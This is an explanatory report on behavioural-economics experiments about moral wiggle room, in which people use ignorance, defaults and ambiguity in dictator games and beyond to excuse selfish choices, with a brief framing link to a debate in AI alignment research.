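# Moral Wiggle Room: How People Use Ignorance, Delegation and Ambiguity to Excuse Selfish Choices, and Whether They Fool Their Own Judgement

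## What is moral wiggle room, and what would show that people fool their own judgement?

A shopper who objects to child labour picks up a cheap pair of jeans and does not ask how the company made them. She could check the company's website or ask a salesperson, and if she learned that children had sewn the jeans, she would put them back. Instead she buys them and goes on thinking of herself as someone who would never buy clothes made by children. Economists and psychologists call the latitude she used *moral wiggle room*, and have studied it for about two decades, mostly through small experiments in which people divide money.

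Ordinary shoppers do seem to behave this way. According to Ohio State News' *The ugly consumer*, they take account of fair labour practices when the information is on the packaging, but will not go to a website or a salesperson for it. Reczek, Irwin and Zane (2022) reject the obvious explanation, that these shoppers do not care much. They write in *Good Intentions* that the consumers who care most about an issue are especially likely to avoid information about it, because they have the hardest time coping with bad news. Avoiding information out of dread is also different from avoiding it in order to have both the jeans and a clear conscience. Indifference, dread and excuse-making look the same in a shop, and a laboratory experiment has a better chance of distinguishing them.

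### The dictator game

Most of these experiments are variants of the dictator game. An experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, a sum of money. The dictator decides how much, if any, to pass to a second participant, the recipient, who starts with nothing and has no say. The two are normally anonymous strangers who play once. A dictator who wanted only money would keep all of it. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews the evidence and finds that a significant number of dictators give something, and that choices cluster at giving nothing and giving half.

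The gifts looked like a preference for fair outcomes. In the related ultimatum game, the recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing, so a generous offer may only be an attempt to avoid rejection. The dictator has no rejection to fear and no reputation to build. The recipient's payoff seemed to be the only remaining explanation for the gift, so economists added it to the utility function, the formula that ranks outcomes by how much a person prefers them. Some versions assume that people dislike inequality, while others assume that they want the total payoff to be large. Capraro and colleagues call all such preferences outcome-based because they depend only on who ends up with how much.

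Someone with outcome-based preferences who would rather give $2.50 than nothing should still prefer to give $2.50 when the experimenter adds another option. List tested this in an experiment that Capraro and colleagues describe. Dictators had $10, recipients had $5, and dictators could give up to $5. About 70% gave something, with a peak at $2.50. In a second condition, dictators could also take $1 from the recipient. Only 20% took it, but the peak at $2.50 disappeared and giving nothing became the most common choice. The new option didn't change the payoffs from any gift, but it meant that giving nothing was no longer the meanest choice available.

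The rival explanation is that many people want to see themselves, or be seen by others, as fair. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) introduced the phrase "moral wiggle room" and reported an experiment where dictators could choose without knowing how their choice affected the recipient. The researchers concluded that many people who behave fairly in the plain game do so mainly because they "intrinsically dislike appearing unfair, either to themselves or others".

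Rabin (1995), in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, had already put a similar contrast into a formal model. "People pursue preferences; they seek to circumvent constraints," he writes. His example is a consumer deciding whether to buy grapes that exploited farm workers may have picked. Let *v*, between 0 and 1, be her enjoyment of the grapes, and let *q* be the probability she assigns to exploitation, which counts as a harm of size 1. If her morality is a preference, she weighs the expected harm against her enjoyment and buys when *q* is no greater than *v*. If it is a constraint, she buys whenever *q* is no greater than some threshold *y*, and gives the possible harm no weight up to that point. If *y* equals *v*, both kinds of consumer make the same choice at every *q*, so an observer could not tell them apart by their purchases.

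The two consumers differ over whether to find out. Suppose, for illustration, that *v* and *y* are both 0.4 and *q* is 0.3, so that both would buy. The consumer with a moral preference expects 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 from buying. If she could learn the truth for free, she would ask, because she would then buy only harmless grapes and expect 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The consumer with a moral constraint gets the full 0.4 without asking, because 0.3 is under her threshold. She would rather not know, because there is a 30% chance that the answer would forbid the purchase, which lowers what she expects to 0.28. Rabin adds the condition that she must be unaware of how she manages her beliefs, or untroubled by it. If she also required her information-gathering to be morally proper, she would behave much like the consumer with a moral preference.

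### Wiggle room, excuses and moral self-assessment

Moral wiggle room is any feature of a situation that lets a person act selfishly without plainly breaking a standard they accept. Robbett, Walsh and Matthews (2024), in *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, say that when the link between choices and outcomes is ambiguous, people can choose selfishly and still see themselves, or be seen by others, as fair. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* gives a weaker and probably more realistic description, in which people need only avoid damaging that image too much, so they may feel slightly worse about themselves and still think the selfish choice worthwhile.

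Hidden consequences are the most studied source of wiggle room. Robbett and colleagues list several others, including games in which the recipient cannot tell whether a person or a computer made the choice. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, sorts wiggle room by what people are conveniently unsure about and whose beliefs they manage. A frequent flyer who accepts a norm against needless emissions may avoid reading about how much her flights emit, so that she stays unsure of the facts. She may also persuade herself that nobody else follows the strict version of the norm, so that she stays unsure what it requires. In both cases she manages her own beliefs. Someone with a large sum to share who lets the recipient think it was small is managing an onlooker's beliefs instead.

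An excuse is a consideration that makes a selfish act seem acceptable and that the person would not accept if it pointed against their interest. The asymmetry comes from Rabin, who observes that we search our minds for ways out of our obligations and mostly do not search for reasons to take on more. An excuse can be true. A shopper who dismisses a report of child labour because it relies on one witness has a fair point, but it is an excuse if she would have been happy with one witness who praised the factory. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of many experiments, uses the word "excuse" for willful ignorance, which means declining easily available information about how one's choice affects others. By the stricter definition given here, ignorance is an excuse for some of the people who choose it and possibly not for others.

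Moral self-assessment is a person's judgement of how good they or their actions are. In the self-signalling models that *Actions and the Self* describes, people are unsure how generous they are and choose partly for what they will infer about themselves from the choice. Self-assessment is easy to confuse with reputation, because a good excuse usually helps both. Experimenters can reduce the influence of reputation with a double-blind procedure, in which even they cannot match choices to people. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, reran Dana and colleagues' experiment under such a procedure. Participants may still imagine an audience, so the procedure never fully separates self-assessment from reputation.

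### Four tests

Whether people fool their own judgement matters for a dispute in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some alignment researchers argue that an agent with real values avoids fooling its own evaluations, because a plan that only looks good to the agent achieves less of what it values. They cite ordinary human deliberation in support. If people seek out flattering views of their own selfish acts, that would count against the argument.

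A selfish choice made in ignorance does not show that the person was looking for an excuse. The following four tests are this report's own, and the experimental literature does not use them as a set.

1. *Restraint.* A moral standard restrains the person when no excuse is available.
2. *Rating.* The excuse improves the person's rating of the act without improving the act by that standard.
3. *Motive.* The person takes the option because of this, and not by accident.
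4. *Search.* The person seeks, creates or pays for such options, instead of only taking what is on offer.

Someone who passes the tests for restraint, rating and motive but not the one for search accepts a convenient excuse when one turns up but does not look for one. This weakness is compatible with avoiding self-deception when planning one's life. Search is the behaviour that is hardest to reconcile with the alignment argument.

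A baseline in which participants see every payoff shows whether they hold back from the selfish choice. In Robbett and colleagues' baseline, one option paid the chooser $1.80 and the partner $0.30, and the other paid each of them $1.50. Anyone who takes the $1.80 there is not holding back, and so needs no excuse to take it in a version that hides the partner's payoff. Robbett and colleagues assigned different people to the two versions, so they could estimate how many people the excuse moves but could not identify them. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) put the same people through both versions, so they could identify individuals who chose generously when they saw the partner's payoff and selfishly when they did not.

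The rating test is harder to run, because the experimenter needs a measure of the person's standard that the excuse has not already affected. Spiekermann describes an experiment in which Konow obtained such a measure. Each participant stuffed ten letters into envelopes. Konow credited them at arbitrary rates, 55 to 75 cents a letter for dictators and 25 to 45 cents for receivers, and told them that the difference had nothing to do with performance. Equal work suggests an equal split, but the credits give the dictator a pretext for keeping more. After dividing the joint earnings, each dictator was unexpectedly asked to divide money between two other people whose credits mirrored those of the first pair, with nothing to gain from the choice. A control group made only this disinterested division, and its choices indicate what people think is fair before they have any stake. If former dictators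 favour the better-credited person more than the control group does, their view of fairness has shifted toward their earlier interest. Spiekermann concedes that they might merely identify with the person who resembles them.

Experimenters can also ask people to rate how fair a choice is. Bicchieri and Chavez, as Spiekermann reports, ran an ultimatum game in which the proposer could split $10 equally, keep $8, or toss a coin between those two divisions, which gave the proposer $6.50 on average. They asked both proposers and receivers whether tossing the coin was fair, so that a difference between the two groups' answers would suggest that self-interest had influenced their judgement.

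Both designs assume that the participant's standard condemns the selfish act, but Spiekermann and Weiss (2016), in *Objective and subjective compliance*, doubt that it always does. On their account, some people follow norms of the form "if I believe that my act does harm, I must refrain", and such a norm may require restraint only once the belief is close to certain. A shopper who avoids documentaries about caged hens then breaks no norm when she buys the cheap eggs. She knows her own preferences and has deceived nobody, including herself, but she has arranged to face a less demanding obligation. If that is right, her act meets her standard and the rating test fails. Spiekermann's earlier paper could supply a reply, since he holds there that people have an obligation to find things out when the information is easy to get and would lead to a better act. Whether the shopper violates her own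 standard therefore depends largely on whether she accepts such an obligation, which her purchases alone cannot show.

An experimenter can test for a motive by removing the supposed reason for the excuse and seeing whether the behaviour survives. For example, tho Pesch and colleagues consider two innocent reasons why people might leave information hidden, a dislike of making trade-offs and inattention. In one condition, participants divide money between themselves and a charity. In another, they divide it between two charities, which keeps the trade-off but removes their own payoff from the decision. In a further condition, one option is better for one charity and no worse for the other, so inattention is the only plausible reason left for not looking. A person who leaves the information hidden only when her own money is at stake is behaving as an excuse-seeker would.

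People's choice of whom to ask can also be evidence of their motive. Spiekermann and Weiss imagine an employer who feels obliged to reward good work with a bonus and can ask two clients for a reference. One is the employee's friend, who reports good work or stays silent, and the other is the employee's foe, who reports bad work or stays silent. An employer who asks only the foe can learn nothing that would raise the bonus. Spiekermann and Weiss built a dictator game on this pattern, with recipients who were more or less deserving. A preference for the foe would be good evidence of motive, because inattention alone gives no reason to prefer the foe. But it would not settle the rating test, because on their own account the employer who asks only the foe still complies with the norm as she understands it.

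The usual hidden-information experiment gives limited evidence that people search for excuses, because the experimenter provides the excuse. The participant starts out ignorant and can stay that way by not clicking a button. Experiments that charge for the excuse give better evidence. Capraro and colleagues report that Dana, Cain and Dawes let dictators pay $1 to leave the game, and Spiekermann and Weiss mention a test by Grossman and van der Weele of whether people will pay to stay ignorant. People are unlikely to pay through inattention, since paying requires them to do something, but they may still be paying to escape an unpleasant trade-off.

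Inventing an excuse is the most demanding form of search, and the hardest to observe. The psychologists Messick and Sentis, whom Rabin quotes, suggested in 1983 that people dividing money consider several conceptions of fairness, work out what each would give them, and choose the ones that serve them best. An experiment to test this would have to record the conceptions people dropped as well as those they kept.

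## What do people do when they can avoid knowing whom their choice hurts?

As their baseline, Dana and colleagues used a dictator game with two options. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and option B paid each of them $5, so a dictator who chose B gave up $1 so that a stranger would get $4 more.

In the hidden-information treatment, a different group of dictators chose between A and B. They knew that A would pay them $6 and B $5, as in the baseline, but not what the recipient would get. The researchers told them that one of two payoff tables applied, with equal probability.

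| Option | Conflicting state (dictator / recipient) | Aligned state (dictator / recipient) |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

The conflicting state is the baseline game. In the aligned state, the recipient's two payoffs are swapped, so A is better for both people. Dictators could click a free button to find out which state applied, or choose without clicking it.

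Spiekermann reports that 74% of dictators chose B in the baseline. In the hidden-information treatment, 44% never clicked, and 86% of those chose A, accepting an even chance of leaving the recipient with $1. Among the dictators who clicked and found a conflict, 25% chose A.

From these figures, an estimated 52% of the dictators would have taken the selfish option, A, if the conflicting table had applied to everyone, compared with 26% in the baseline. That total combines the roughly 38% who stayed ignorant and took A (0.44 × 0.86) with the 14% who looked and took A anyway (0.56 × 0.25).

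The paper's own count for the conflicting state is higher. *Behavioral Biases in Information Acquisition* (Feiler, 2007), a doctoral thesis that followed up the experiment, reports that A was chosen by 5 of 19 baseline dictators and by 10 of the 16 hidden-information dictators (63%) for whom the conflicting table applied. Eight of those 16 did not look, and all eight took A. In the aligned state, only 67% of those who did not look took A, according to the percentages that Larson and Capra tabulate, which fits four people out of six. Dictators who have not looked cannot respond to which table applies, so the difference between the two groups must be chance. The 52% pools both groups and is probably the better estimate.

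These samples are small. A Fisher exact test on 5 of 19 against 10 of 16 gives a p-value of about 0.04, so a gap this large would turn up about one time in 25 if hiding the payoffs made no difference. The 25% figure for informed dictators comes from two people out of eight. Two dictators who stayed ignorant chose B, which cost them a dollar and was as likely to hurt the recipient as to help, so they may have been confused or had motives that nobody anticipated. Feiler adds that, since each treatment used different people, the baseline group may have contained more people who like equal outcomes.

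### Why a preference over payoffs cannot explain the result

Economists took notice of the experiment because outcome-based preferences cannot explain its result. A dictator with such preferences may care about the recipient a great deal or not at all, but she values a given pair of payoffs the same however it comes about. The value she places on getting $6 while the recipient gets $1 is written *u*(6, 1), and so on for other pairs.

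If she chooses B in the baseline, then *u*(5, 5) is greater than *u*(6, 1). It is also safe to assume that she prefers (6, 5) to (5, 1), where both people do better. Let *p* be the probability of the aligned state. If she looks, she can choose A in the aligned state and B in the conflicting one, which gives her an expected value of

*p* · *u*(6, 5) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(5, 5).

If she takes A without looking, she gets the same value in the aligned state but *u*(6, 1) in the conflicting one. Looking is therefore better by (1 − *p*) · [*u*(5, 5) − *u*(6, 1)], which is positive unless she is certain that the state is aligned. Looking is also better than taking B without looking, by *p* · [*u*(6, 5) − *u*(5, 1)]. So a person who is fair when she knows the facts, and who cares only about payoffs, always looks.

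Feiler applies the economists Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, in which a person loses β for every dollar by which she is ahead of the other player. She chooses B in the baseline if 5 is greater than 6 − 5β, that is, if β is above 0.2. If β is 0.5, for example, (6, 1) is worth 3.5 to her, (5, 5) is worth 5, (6, 5) is worth 5.5 and (5, 1) is worth 3. At even odds, looking before she chooses is worth 5.25, choosing A without looking is worth 4.5 and choosing B without looking is worth 4. She would therefore lose at least 0.75 by not looking, which is most of the dollar at stake.

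A dictator who prefers (6, 1) to (5, 5) will take A whatever the button shows, so it makes no difference to her whether she clicks. Theories of this kind can therefore explain some ignorance, but only among people who would have been selfish anyway, about 26% of dictators if the baseline is a fair guide. They also predict that hiding the payoffs will leave the overall rate of selfish choices unchanged. In the experiment, 44% of dictators stayed ignorant and the rate of selfish choices roughly doubled.

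The proof assumes that the dictator notices the button and thinks one step ahead, which some people fail to do. It also assumes that the value of an outcome does not depend on what she knew when she chose. If knowingly leaving someone with $1 feels worse than possibly leaving someone with $1, she can have a good reason to stay ignorant. Spiekermann thinks theories about managing one's image are more promising for this reason, though he also allows for dictators who sincerely believe that fairness requires less of them under uncertainty. The experiment is evidence that preferences over payoffs do not fully explain generosity, but it does not establish which theory should replace that account.

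### The same people with and without the facts

To avoid comparing different groups, Feiler had 54 undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology play both versions. Each made 20 decisions as a dictator, with no feedback between them. She used four sets of payoffs, one identical to the original, and set the probability of the aligned state at 0, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100%. At 0, students knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, as in the baseline. The software made everyone wait 30 seconds before choosing, so nobody could save time by leaving the payoffs hidden.

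With the original payoffs, 32 of the 54 students chose B when they knew there was a conflict, and 22 chose A. At even odds, only four of the 32 left the payoffs hidden, compared with 16 of the 22. Most of the students who stayed ignorant in this experiment were therefore those who had chosen A even when they knew there was a conflict.

The share of fair-minded people who switched to the selfish choice when the payoffs were hidden is also much smaller than the original experiment suggests. If selfish choices rise from 26% to 52%, and nobody becomes fairer when the payoffs are hidden, then 26 of every 74 fair dictators must have switched, or about 35%. In Feiler's experiment, four of 32 did, or 12.5%. Some of the difference may come from the design. Feiler paid one dollar for every 15 units of experimental money, so choosing A gained a student only about seven cents a round. Students who had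 just faced the open conflict, or were about to, may have tried to be consistent. They were also recipients of other students' decisions, which Feiler expected to make them slightly fairer.

The fair-minded students looked less often when harm was unlikely. When there was an 80% chance that the payoffs were aligned, nine of the 32 left them hidden, compared with four at even odds. Across all four payoff sets, 22 students chose B every time they knew of a conflict. Twelve of them always looked, and seven skipped exactly one opportunity to look, each time when the chance of harm was 20%.

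Rabin's consumer with a moral constraint, who ignores possible harms below her threshold, would behave in roughly this way. Inequality aversion predicts that a fair student will look whatever the probability, and at least 16 of the 54 students violated that prediction at some point. Feiler also considered a self-image model, in which people like to look because the good choice will reflect well on them, so they look more when the payoffs are likely to be aligned. She counted 27 cases in which someone who was fair in the open conflict looked under some probabilities but not others. Rabin's model fitted 18 of them and the self-image model fitted three. This is decent support for a threshold, though Feiler concedes that Rabin's model did well partly because it allows several kinds of behaviour without specifying who will show which. A threshold also fits someone who has weighed the odds and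 honestly thinks a 20% risk is acceptable, but honest weighing is harder to reconcile with the fact that finding out was free.

### How well the finding has held up

The original result held up in Larson and Capra's double-blind version, in which dictators opened one of two folders, one labelled as revealing the recipient's payoffs and the other as not revealing them. Staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out, and 53% stayed ignorant. When the conflicting table applied, 78% of dictators took the selfish option, compared with 22% in the baseline. This was another small experiment, with 54 participants, only half of them dictators. Among dictators who looked and found a conflict, 60% (apparently three people out of five) chose A, which differs a good deal from the original figure. Larson and Capra suggest that these dictators had some cover too, because the recipient could not tell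 whether they had looked.

Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, reviewed the experiments that followed. They obtained ignorance rates for 14 published studies that used the hidden-information game. Overall, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) did not find out how their choice would affect the other person. The median rate was 44%, the same as in 2007, and in 11 of the 14 studies more than a third of participants stayed ignorant. Participants have stayed ignorant in pen-and-paper experiments, on online labour platforms, when the recipient was a charity and, in some studies, when staying ignorant cost money.

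The 45% includes people who would have chosen selfishly anyway, not just those who use ignorance as an excuse. Feiler's data suggest that they could make up most of the 45%. Others may not have been paying attention. A few seem to avoid information for generous reasons. The review cites two studies in which some participants declined to see the payoffs to commit themselves to the kinder option, although this was rare and tended to disappear after small changes to the experiment.

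The rate also varies widely, from 16% in one study to 73% in another. Grossman and Hua can explain some of the variation. People look more when information is cheap and when being fair costs them little. They look less under time pressure and when the selfish option is unlikely to hurt anyone, as Feiler's students did. These effects are in the direction we would expect if people were trading money against discomfort.

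Other differences have no good explanation yet. In one experiment, far fewer people stayed ignorant when the decision to look and the decision about the money appeared on separate screens, but an earlier experimenter who tried both layouts found almost no difference. In one study, asking participants what they believed about other people greatly reduced ignorance. Some researchers found in pilot studies that small changes in the wording of a prompt had large effects. Appeals to empathy made no difference to how many people looked in the studies that tried them.

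Grossman and Hua also list four null results, from one study with Norwegian participants, one in a donation setting and two built around trust. They infer that the use of moral wiggle room depends on the social setting and on how the people involved are related, which is plausible but hard to turn into a prediction. Donations, for example, cannot be a simple exception, because other experiments with charities reproduced the original finding. The safest conclusion is that a large minority of people will leave the consequences of their choice hidden in most versions of this game, and that nobody can yet predict how large that minority will be in a new one.

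### Refugees, charities and meat

In the hidden-information game, a single click might cost the participant a dollar. Outside the game, there is more to learn about other people's needs, and what people stand to lose by learning it is less definite. Feiler's second experiment was a little closer to these conditions. Participants could read as much or as little as they liked about a charity before deciding what to give, and those who read more gave more. Generous people might simply have read more, so in another version she made participants read descriptions of different lengths. Longer descriptions led to larger donations. People who would rather not give therefore have a reason to stop reading early, whether or not they are aware of it.

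Freddi (2021), in *Do People Avoid Morally Relevant Information?*, looked for the same thing among newspaper readers. More than 160,000 people applied for asylum in Sweden in 2015, about 1.6% of the population and roughly twice as many as the authorities had forecast that summer. The Swedish Migration Board housed applicants wherever it could while they waited for a decision, and local governments had no say in where they were placed. The rise in the number of refugees in a municipality therefore had little to do with what its residents liked to read.

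Freddi (2017), the working-paper version with the same title, uses data on clicks from each of Sweden's 290 municipalities on 1,731 articles about refugees in *Dagens Nyheter*, a leading national newspaper. When the number of refugees per resident rose by one standard deviation (a measure of spread), the click rate on these articles fell by 0.18 standard deviations. The fall was 36% larger for articles whose headlines were likely to arouse compassion than for those that reported neutral facts. It was also larger where there were more unaccompanied children and more refugees in hospital, who presumably have the strongest claim on people's help.

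Freddi gives evidence against three other explanations. The first is that residents needed the newspaper less because they were learning about refugees at first hand, but the fall was largest in the first two months of the crisis, when they had had little time to meet any. The second is that readers were spread thinly over a growing number of articles, but compassionate articles were relatively few and lost the most clicks. The third is that opinion turned against refugees in places that felt overwhelmed. If so, she would expect the largest fall in municipalities that had been welcoming before, but the fall there was smaller.

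These replies are good but incomplete. Residents of a town that was never keen on refugees may skip a sympathetic article because they disagree with it, without feeling any pressure to help. Others may avoid such stories only because they find them distressing, like the shoppers who avoid bad news because they care. Freddi's data are counts of clicks by municipality, so they cannot show whether the people who stopped reading then did less for refugees, or whether they would have done more had they read on. The study is good evidence that people avoid morally uncomfortable news when it becomes relevant to them, but weaker evidence that they do so in order to act selfishly with a clear conscience.

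The evidence on meat is less consistent. *Appetite for Ignorance* (Droz, Buechel, Capra and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed findings from two independent studies of whether eating meat changes what people want to know about the harm it does to the environment, to animals and to their own health. Eating beef did cause people to avoid information about the environmental effects of cattle. This suggests that people may also use ignorance to stay comfortable with something they have already done. The hidden-information game cannot detect this, because the dictator decides whether to look before she chooses. Grossman and Hua single out the study in their review, but draw the more cautious lesson that conclusions in this area can depend on the details of the experimental design.

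## Is staying ignorant an excuse, or is it inattention?

When a dictator in the hidden-information game takes option A without clicking the button, the experimenter doesn't learn why. She may have wanted the extra dollar without having to know that it cost a stranger four. She may have overlooked the button, or seen it and not understood what it was for. She may not have cared what the recipient got, and so had no reason to look. Or she may have accepted the default, which in the original experiment was to remain ignorant.

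She may also sincerely think that fairness requires less of her when she does not know the facts. At even odds, the recipient's expected payoff is $3 from either option, so if she chooses without looking, A is on average no worse for the recipient than B. That alone would not excuse her from looking, but the kind of norm Spiekermann and Weiss describe would, because it does not require her to find out whether she is doing harm.

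The original result does not rule out the innocent explanations. Indifference can explain some of the ignorance, but not the rise in selfish choices. Inattention can explain both, because a fair-minded dictator who overlooks the button sees only her own payoff and will probably take the option that pays her more. A mixture of indifferent and inattentive people could therefore produce the whole pattern without anyone looking for an excuse.

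### Changing the default

Larson and Capra worried that the original button made ignorance too convenient, because clicking it took effort and delayed the dictator's payment. People also tend to judge a harmful omission less harshly than an equally harmful act, so not clicking may have felt more innocent than refusing to look. In their version, every dictator had to open one of two folders, which removed the difference in effort and delay. They concede that opening the folder marked "do not reveal" may still feel like an omission. Fewer than 20 dictators faced the folders, so the 53% rate of ignorance is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 30% to over 70%.

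Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, varied the default. When dictators had to click to see the payoffs, 45% stayed ignorant. When they had to click to choose between seeing the payoffs and not seeing them, 25% stayed ignorant. When they would see the payoffs unless they clicked to hide them, only 3% stayed ignorant.

Following the default could explain why ignorance almost vanished in the last version, but not why a quarter of dictators chose it when there was no default. Indifference could account for much of that quarter. If a third of dictators did not care about the recipient and picked a button at random, half of them, or about 17% of all dictators, would end up ignorant.

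In the working-paper version of *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, Grossman concludes that people use ignorance to avoid a moral decision if they can do so passively, but that having to choose it "betrays its usefulness" as an excuse. This is plausible, but inattention also predicts the fall from 45% to 25%, because people can't overlook a question they must answer to continue.

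Experiments on screen layout give mixed evidence that inattention explains some of the ignorance. In one, using separate screens greatly reduced ignorance, even though ignorance was still the default and would have been just as good an excuse. Some people in the single-screen version had therefore probably chosen between the payoffs without considering the button. But a comparison of Grossman's 2014 experiment with an unpublished single-screen version of it found almost no difference, and Grossman and Hua leave open whether such effects come from effort, attention or the prominence of the moral question.

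### Taking away the reason for an excuse

Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tried to measure how much ignorance there would be if nobody needed an excuse. Some participants played the usual game. Others saw the same payoff tables and could also reveal the true one, but the chooser's share went to another participant. These choosers had no selfish choice to excuse, and if they wanted to think of themselves as fair, they could look and pick the fairer option without giving up any money. Exley and Kessler therefore attribute only the extra ignorance in the usual game to image concerns, by which they mean mainly the wish to think well of oneself.

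They ran this comparison six times, as part of a project with 6,421 participants. One study took place in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, and the others recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All participants had to answer questions about the rules correctly before choosing.

| Study | Ignorant, own money at stake | Ignorant, only strangers' money | Share of ignorance attributed to image |
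|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (online) | 67% | 54% | 19% |
| 2 (online) | 72% | 55% | 24% |
| 3 (online) | 65% | 51% | 22% |
| 4 (students, original stakes) | 62% | 41% | 34% |
| 5 (online) | 65% | 56% | 14% |
| 6 (online, original stakes) | 73% | 52% | 29% |

In every study, more people stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, though in Study 5 the difference was only marginally significant. But most of the ignorance remained when people had no selfish choice to excuse.

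Earlier researchers often took the share of people who stayed ignorant, subtracted the share who chose selfishly when they knew the payoffs, and treated the remainder as people looking for an excuse. In Exley and Kessler's data, this simpler calculation would attribute 40% to 56% of ignorance to concern for image, about twice as much as their own method does. It can also underestimate the role of image, because people who would be selfish anyway may still prefer not to know the consequences.

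Some of the remaining ignorance seems to come from a dislike of trade-offs or of bad news. In Studies 2 and 3, Exley and Kessler also tried a version in which option A paid the first person 50 cents, the same as option B, instead of 60. The two people's interests then never conflicted, and neither table was worse news than the other. Among participants dividing money between strangers, ignorance fell from 54% to 44%.

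Indifference does not easily explain why 44% still did not look. When Exley and Kessler told participants the payoffs in this version, 92% chose the option that was better for the second person. Most people evidently cared enough to help a stranger when doing so did not lower their own payoff, but many did not check which option would help.

In this version, fewer participants stayed ignorant when they had to decide whether to look before they could choose an option. Ignorance fell from 45% to 20% when the money went to strangers, and from 47% to 25% when the chooser received the fixed 50 cents. Nobody had a selfish choice to excuse in either case, so the change must have worked through attention, effort or understanding. Random clicking cannot explain the whole drop. Someone who clicks at random stays ignorant two times in three when the options are A, B and "reveal", and one time in two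 when she must first answer yes or no. Even if everyone clicked at random, ignorance would therefore fall by only 17 points, less than the 25 and 22 points observed.

This suggests that inattention produced some of the fall that Grossman found, though he may still be right that the excuse also loses its value. In Study 5, with the original conflict of interest, making people decide whether to look reduced ignorance from 65% to 21%, about the rate Exley and Kessler found in Study 3 when nobody needed an excuse. The match may be partly chance because the participants came from different studies, but there is little sign here that people use ignorance as an excuse once they have to actively choose it.

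One objection to this method is that people may be less attentive when none of the money is theirs. Ignorance would then be too high in the comparison group, and Exley and Kessler would underestimate the role of image. To check, they ran a version in which the chooser received both people's payoffs. Choosing A without looking earned her 90 cents on average, while looking first would have earned her $1.05. Even so, 55% did not look, almost the same as the 56% when people divided money between strangers. This is the clearest evidence that much of the ignorance in these games has nothing to do with morality, since these people passed up free information that would have made them money.

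Exley and Kessler's estimates could also be too high. A person who would take 60 cents over 50 regardless of the effect on a stranger has no use for the information in the usual game. She may be happy to be fair when dividing other people's money, which makes the information useful to her. If she looks only in that case, the method counts her ignorance in the usual game as protecting her image, although she was indifferent to the stranger's payoff. Paying both amounts to the chooser has the same problem, because it gives even the most selfish person a reason to look.

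### The sorting test

Another way to investigate motives, called the sorting test, is to compare participants who clicked to learn the payoffs with participants who learned them because the experimenter showed them to everyone. When their interests conflict with the recipient's, both groups face the same choice with the same facts. If people overlook the button by accident, and generous people do so as often as selfish ones, the two groups should be equally generous. If less generous people tend to avoid the information, those who chose to look should be more generous than those who had no choice.

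Vu and colleagues applied it in their meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, which covers 56 treatment effects, or comparisons between versions of the game. Overall, 40% of participants avoided information that they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when the experimenter provided it. Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, by Vu and her co-author Margarita Leib, gives the rates as 39% and 55%. ACSH's *Willful Ignorance* notes that the data came from 22 earlier studies, all of them in rich Western countries.

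People who had chosen to look were seven percentage points more likely to be altruistic than people who had no choice. Vu and Leib argue that confusion, laziness or even indifference could not have produced this difference alone. They are probably right about confusion, unless attentive participants also tend to be kinder. But indifferent people have little reason to look, so the group that does will include fewer of them and seem more generous. Grossman and van der Weele (2013) likewise argue in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* that if finding out takes even a little effort, people who care only about their own money will not bother. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Vu claims only that distraction and confusion alone would not produce the difference, which is easier to defend.

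Of every 100 participants, 55 would be altruistic if they knew the payoffs, and 60 choose to look. If 62% of those who look are altruistic, they include 37 of the 55, and the other 18 are among the 40 who stay ignorant. By this rough estimate, about a third of the generous participants did not look, compared with about half of the selfish ones. The gap was much larger among Feiler's students, whom she observed both with and without the facts.

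The 18 are the people whose behaviour ignorance could change, and their number is close to the 15.6-point fall in altruism. Some of them presumably wanted an excuse, and others didn't notice the button. The sorting test cannot show how many were in each group, because it detects a difference between generous and selfish people, not their motives. Vu and colleagues are suitably cautious, concluding that ignorance is "in part" willful and driven by excuse-seeking and a wish to maintain one's self-image (quoted in Big Think).

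### Looking after the decision

Grossman and van der Weele tested whether dictators had a motive for staying ignorant by changing when they could find out which payoff table was real. In one treatment, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, dictators played the usual game, and 54% stayed ignorant. In the other, dictators first entered a choice for each payoff table, and the computer carried out the one that applied. They could still click the button to see which table that was, but the answer could no longer affect their decision.

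People who care only about payoffs should look less in this treatment, because the information has become useless. Lazy people have no more reason to click than before. People who used ignorance as an excuse no longer gain from it, since they have already stated what they would do if their choice hurt the recipient. The share who stayed ignorant fell to 26%. Of the 17 dictators who took A in both tables, only 29% did not look, so most of the selfish dictators were curious enough to click once the answer could not put them in a difficult position.

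This is better evidence of a motive than the sorting test provides, and it suggests that about half of the original ignorance (28 of 54 points) was strategic. The experiment had only a few dozen dictators in each treatment, however. Entering a choice for each table removes the excuse, but it also makes a dictator think about both tables, which could correct inattention.

In a second experiment, in Frankfurt, dictators had to click one button to get the information or another to stay ignorant, and the price of each varied. Charging €0.50 for the information more than doubled the rate of ignorance, as almost any theory would predict. Charging €0.50 for ignorance more than halved the rate, but four of the 33 dictators (12%) still paid. Laziness and indifference don't explain why someone would pay to stay ignorant, though confusion might. The sample was small, so the true rate could be anywhere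 from 4% to 28%.

It is also unclear why 12% would pay for ignorance when only 3% of Grossman's dictators clicked for it when it was free. Asking for ignorance may have felt less conspicuous in Frankfurt, where everyone had to click something. With samples of this size, the difference could also be due to chance.

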